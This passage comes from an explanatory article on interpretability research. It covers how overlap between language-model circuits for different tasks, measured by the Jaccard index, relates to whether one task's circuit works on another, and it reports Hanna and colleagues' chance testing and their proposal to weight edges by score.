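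They then compared circuits for different tasks, running each circuit on the other circuits' tasks. Across all pairs, faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 with the overlap in components and 0.83 with the overlap in edges. Much of this comes from the extremes, where nearly disjoint circuits fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones succeed. At moderate overlap, the index says little:

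| Pair of tasks | Jaccard index of components | Faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a word's category, naming a capital's country | 0.58 | 0.61 one way, 0.2 the other |
| "Greater than" with prices, "greater than" in number sequences | 0.64 | High both ways |

In the first pair, the category circuit works moderately well for capitals, perhaps because it is much larger, but the capital circuit mostly fails on categories. The Jaccard index can't represent this difference because it is the same in both directions.

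The index for components was at least 0.25 even between unrelated tasks. Hanna and colleagues tested the overlaps against chance with the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability that two random sets share at least a certain number of members. This test can rule out coincidence, but it can't show that the shared parts perform the same function or that the behavior depends on them. Hanna and colleagues suggest weighting each edge by its score when comparing circuits, so that missing an essential edge would count for more than missing a minor one. Researchers would then have to publish their edge scores along with the circuit.
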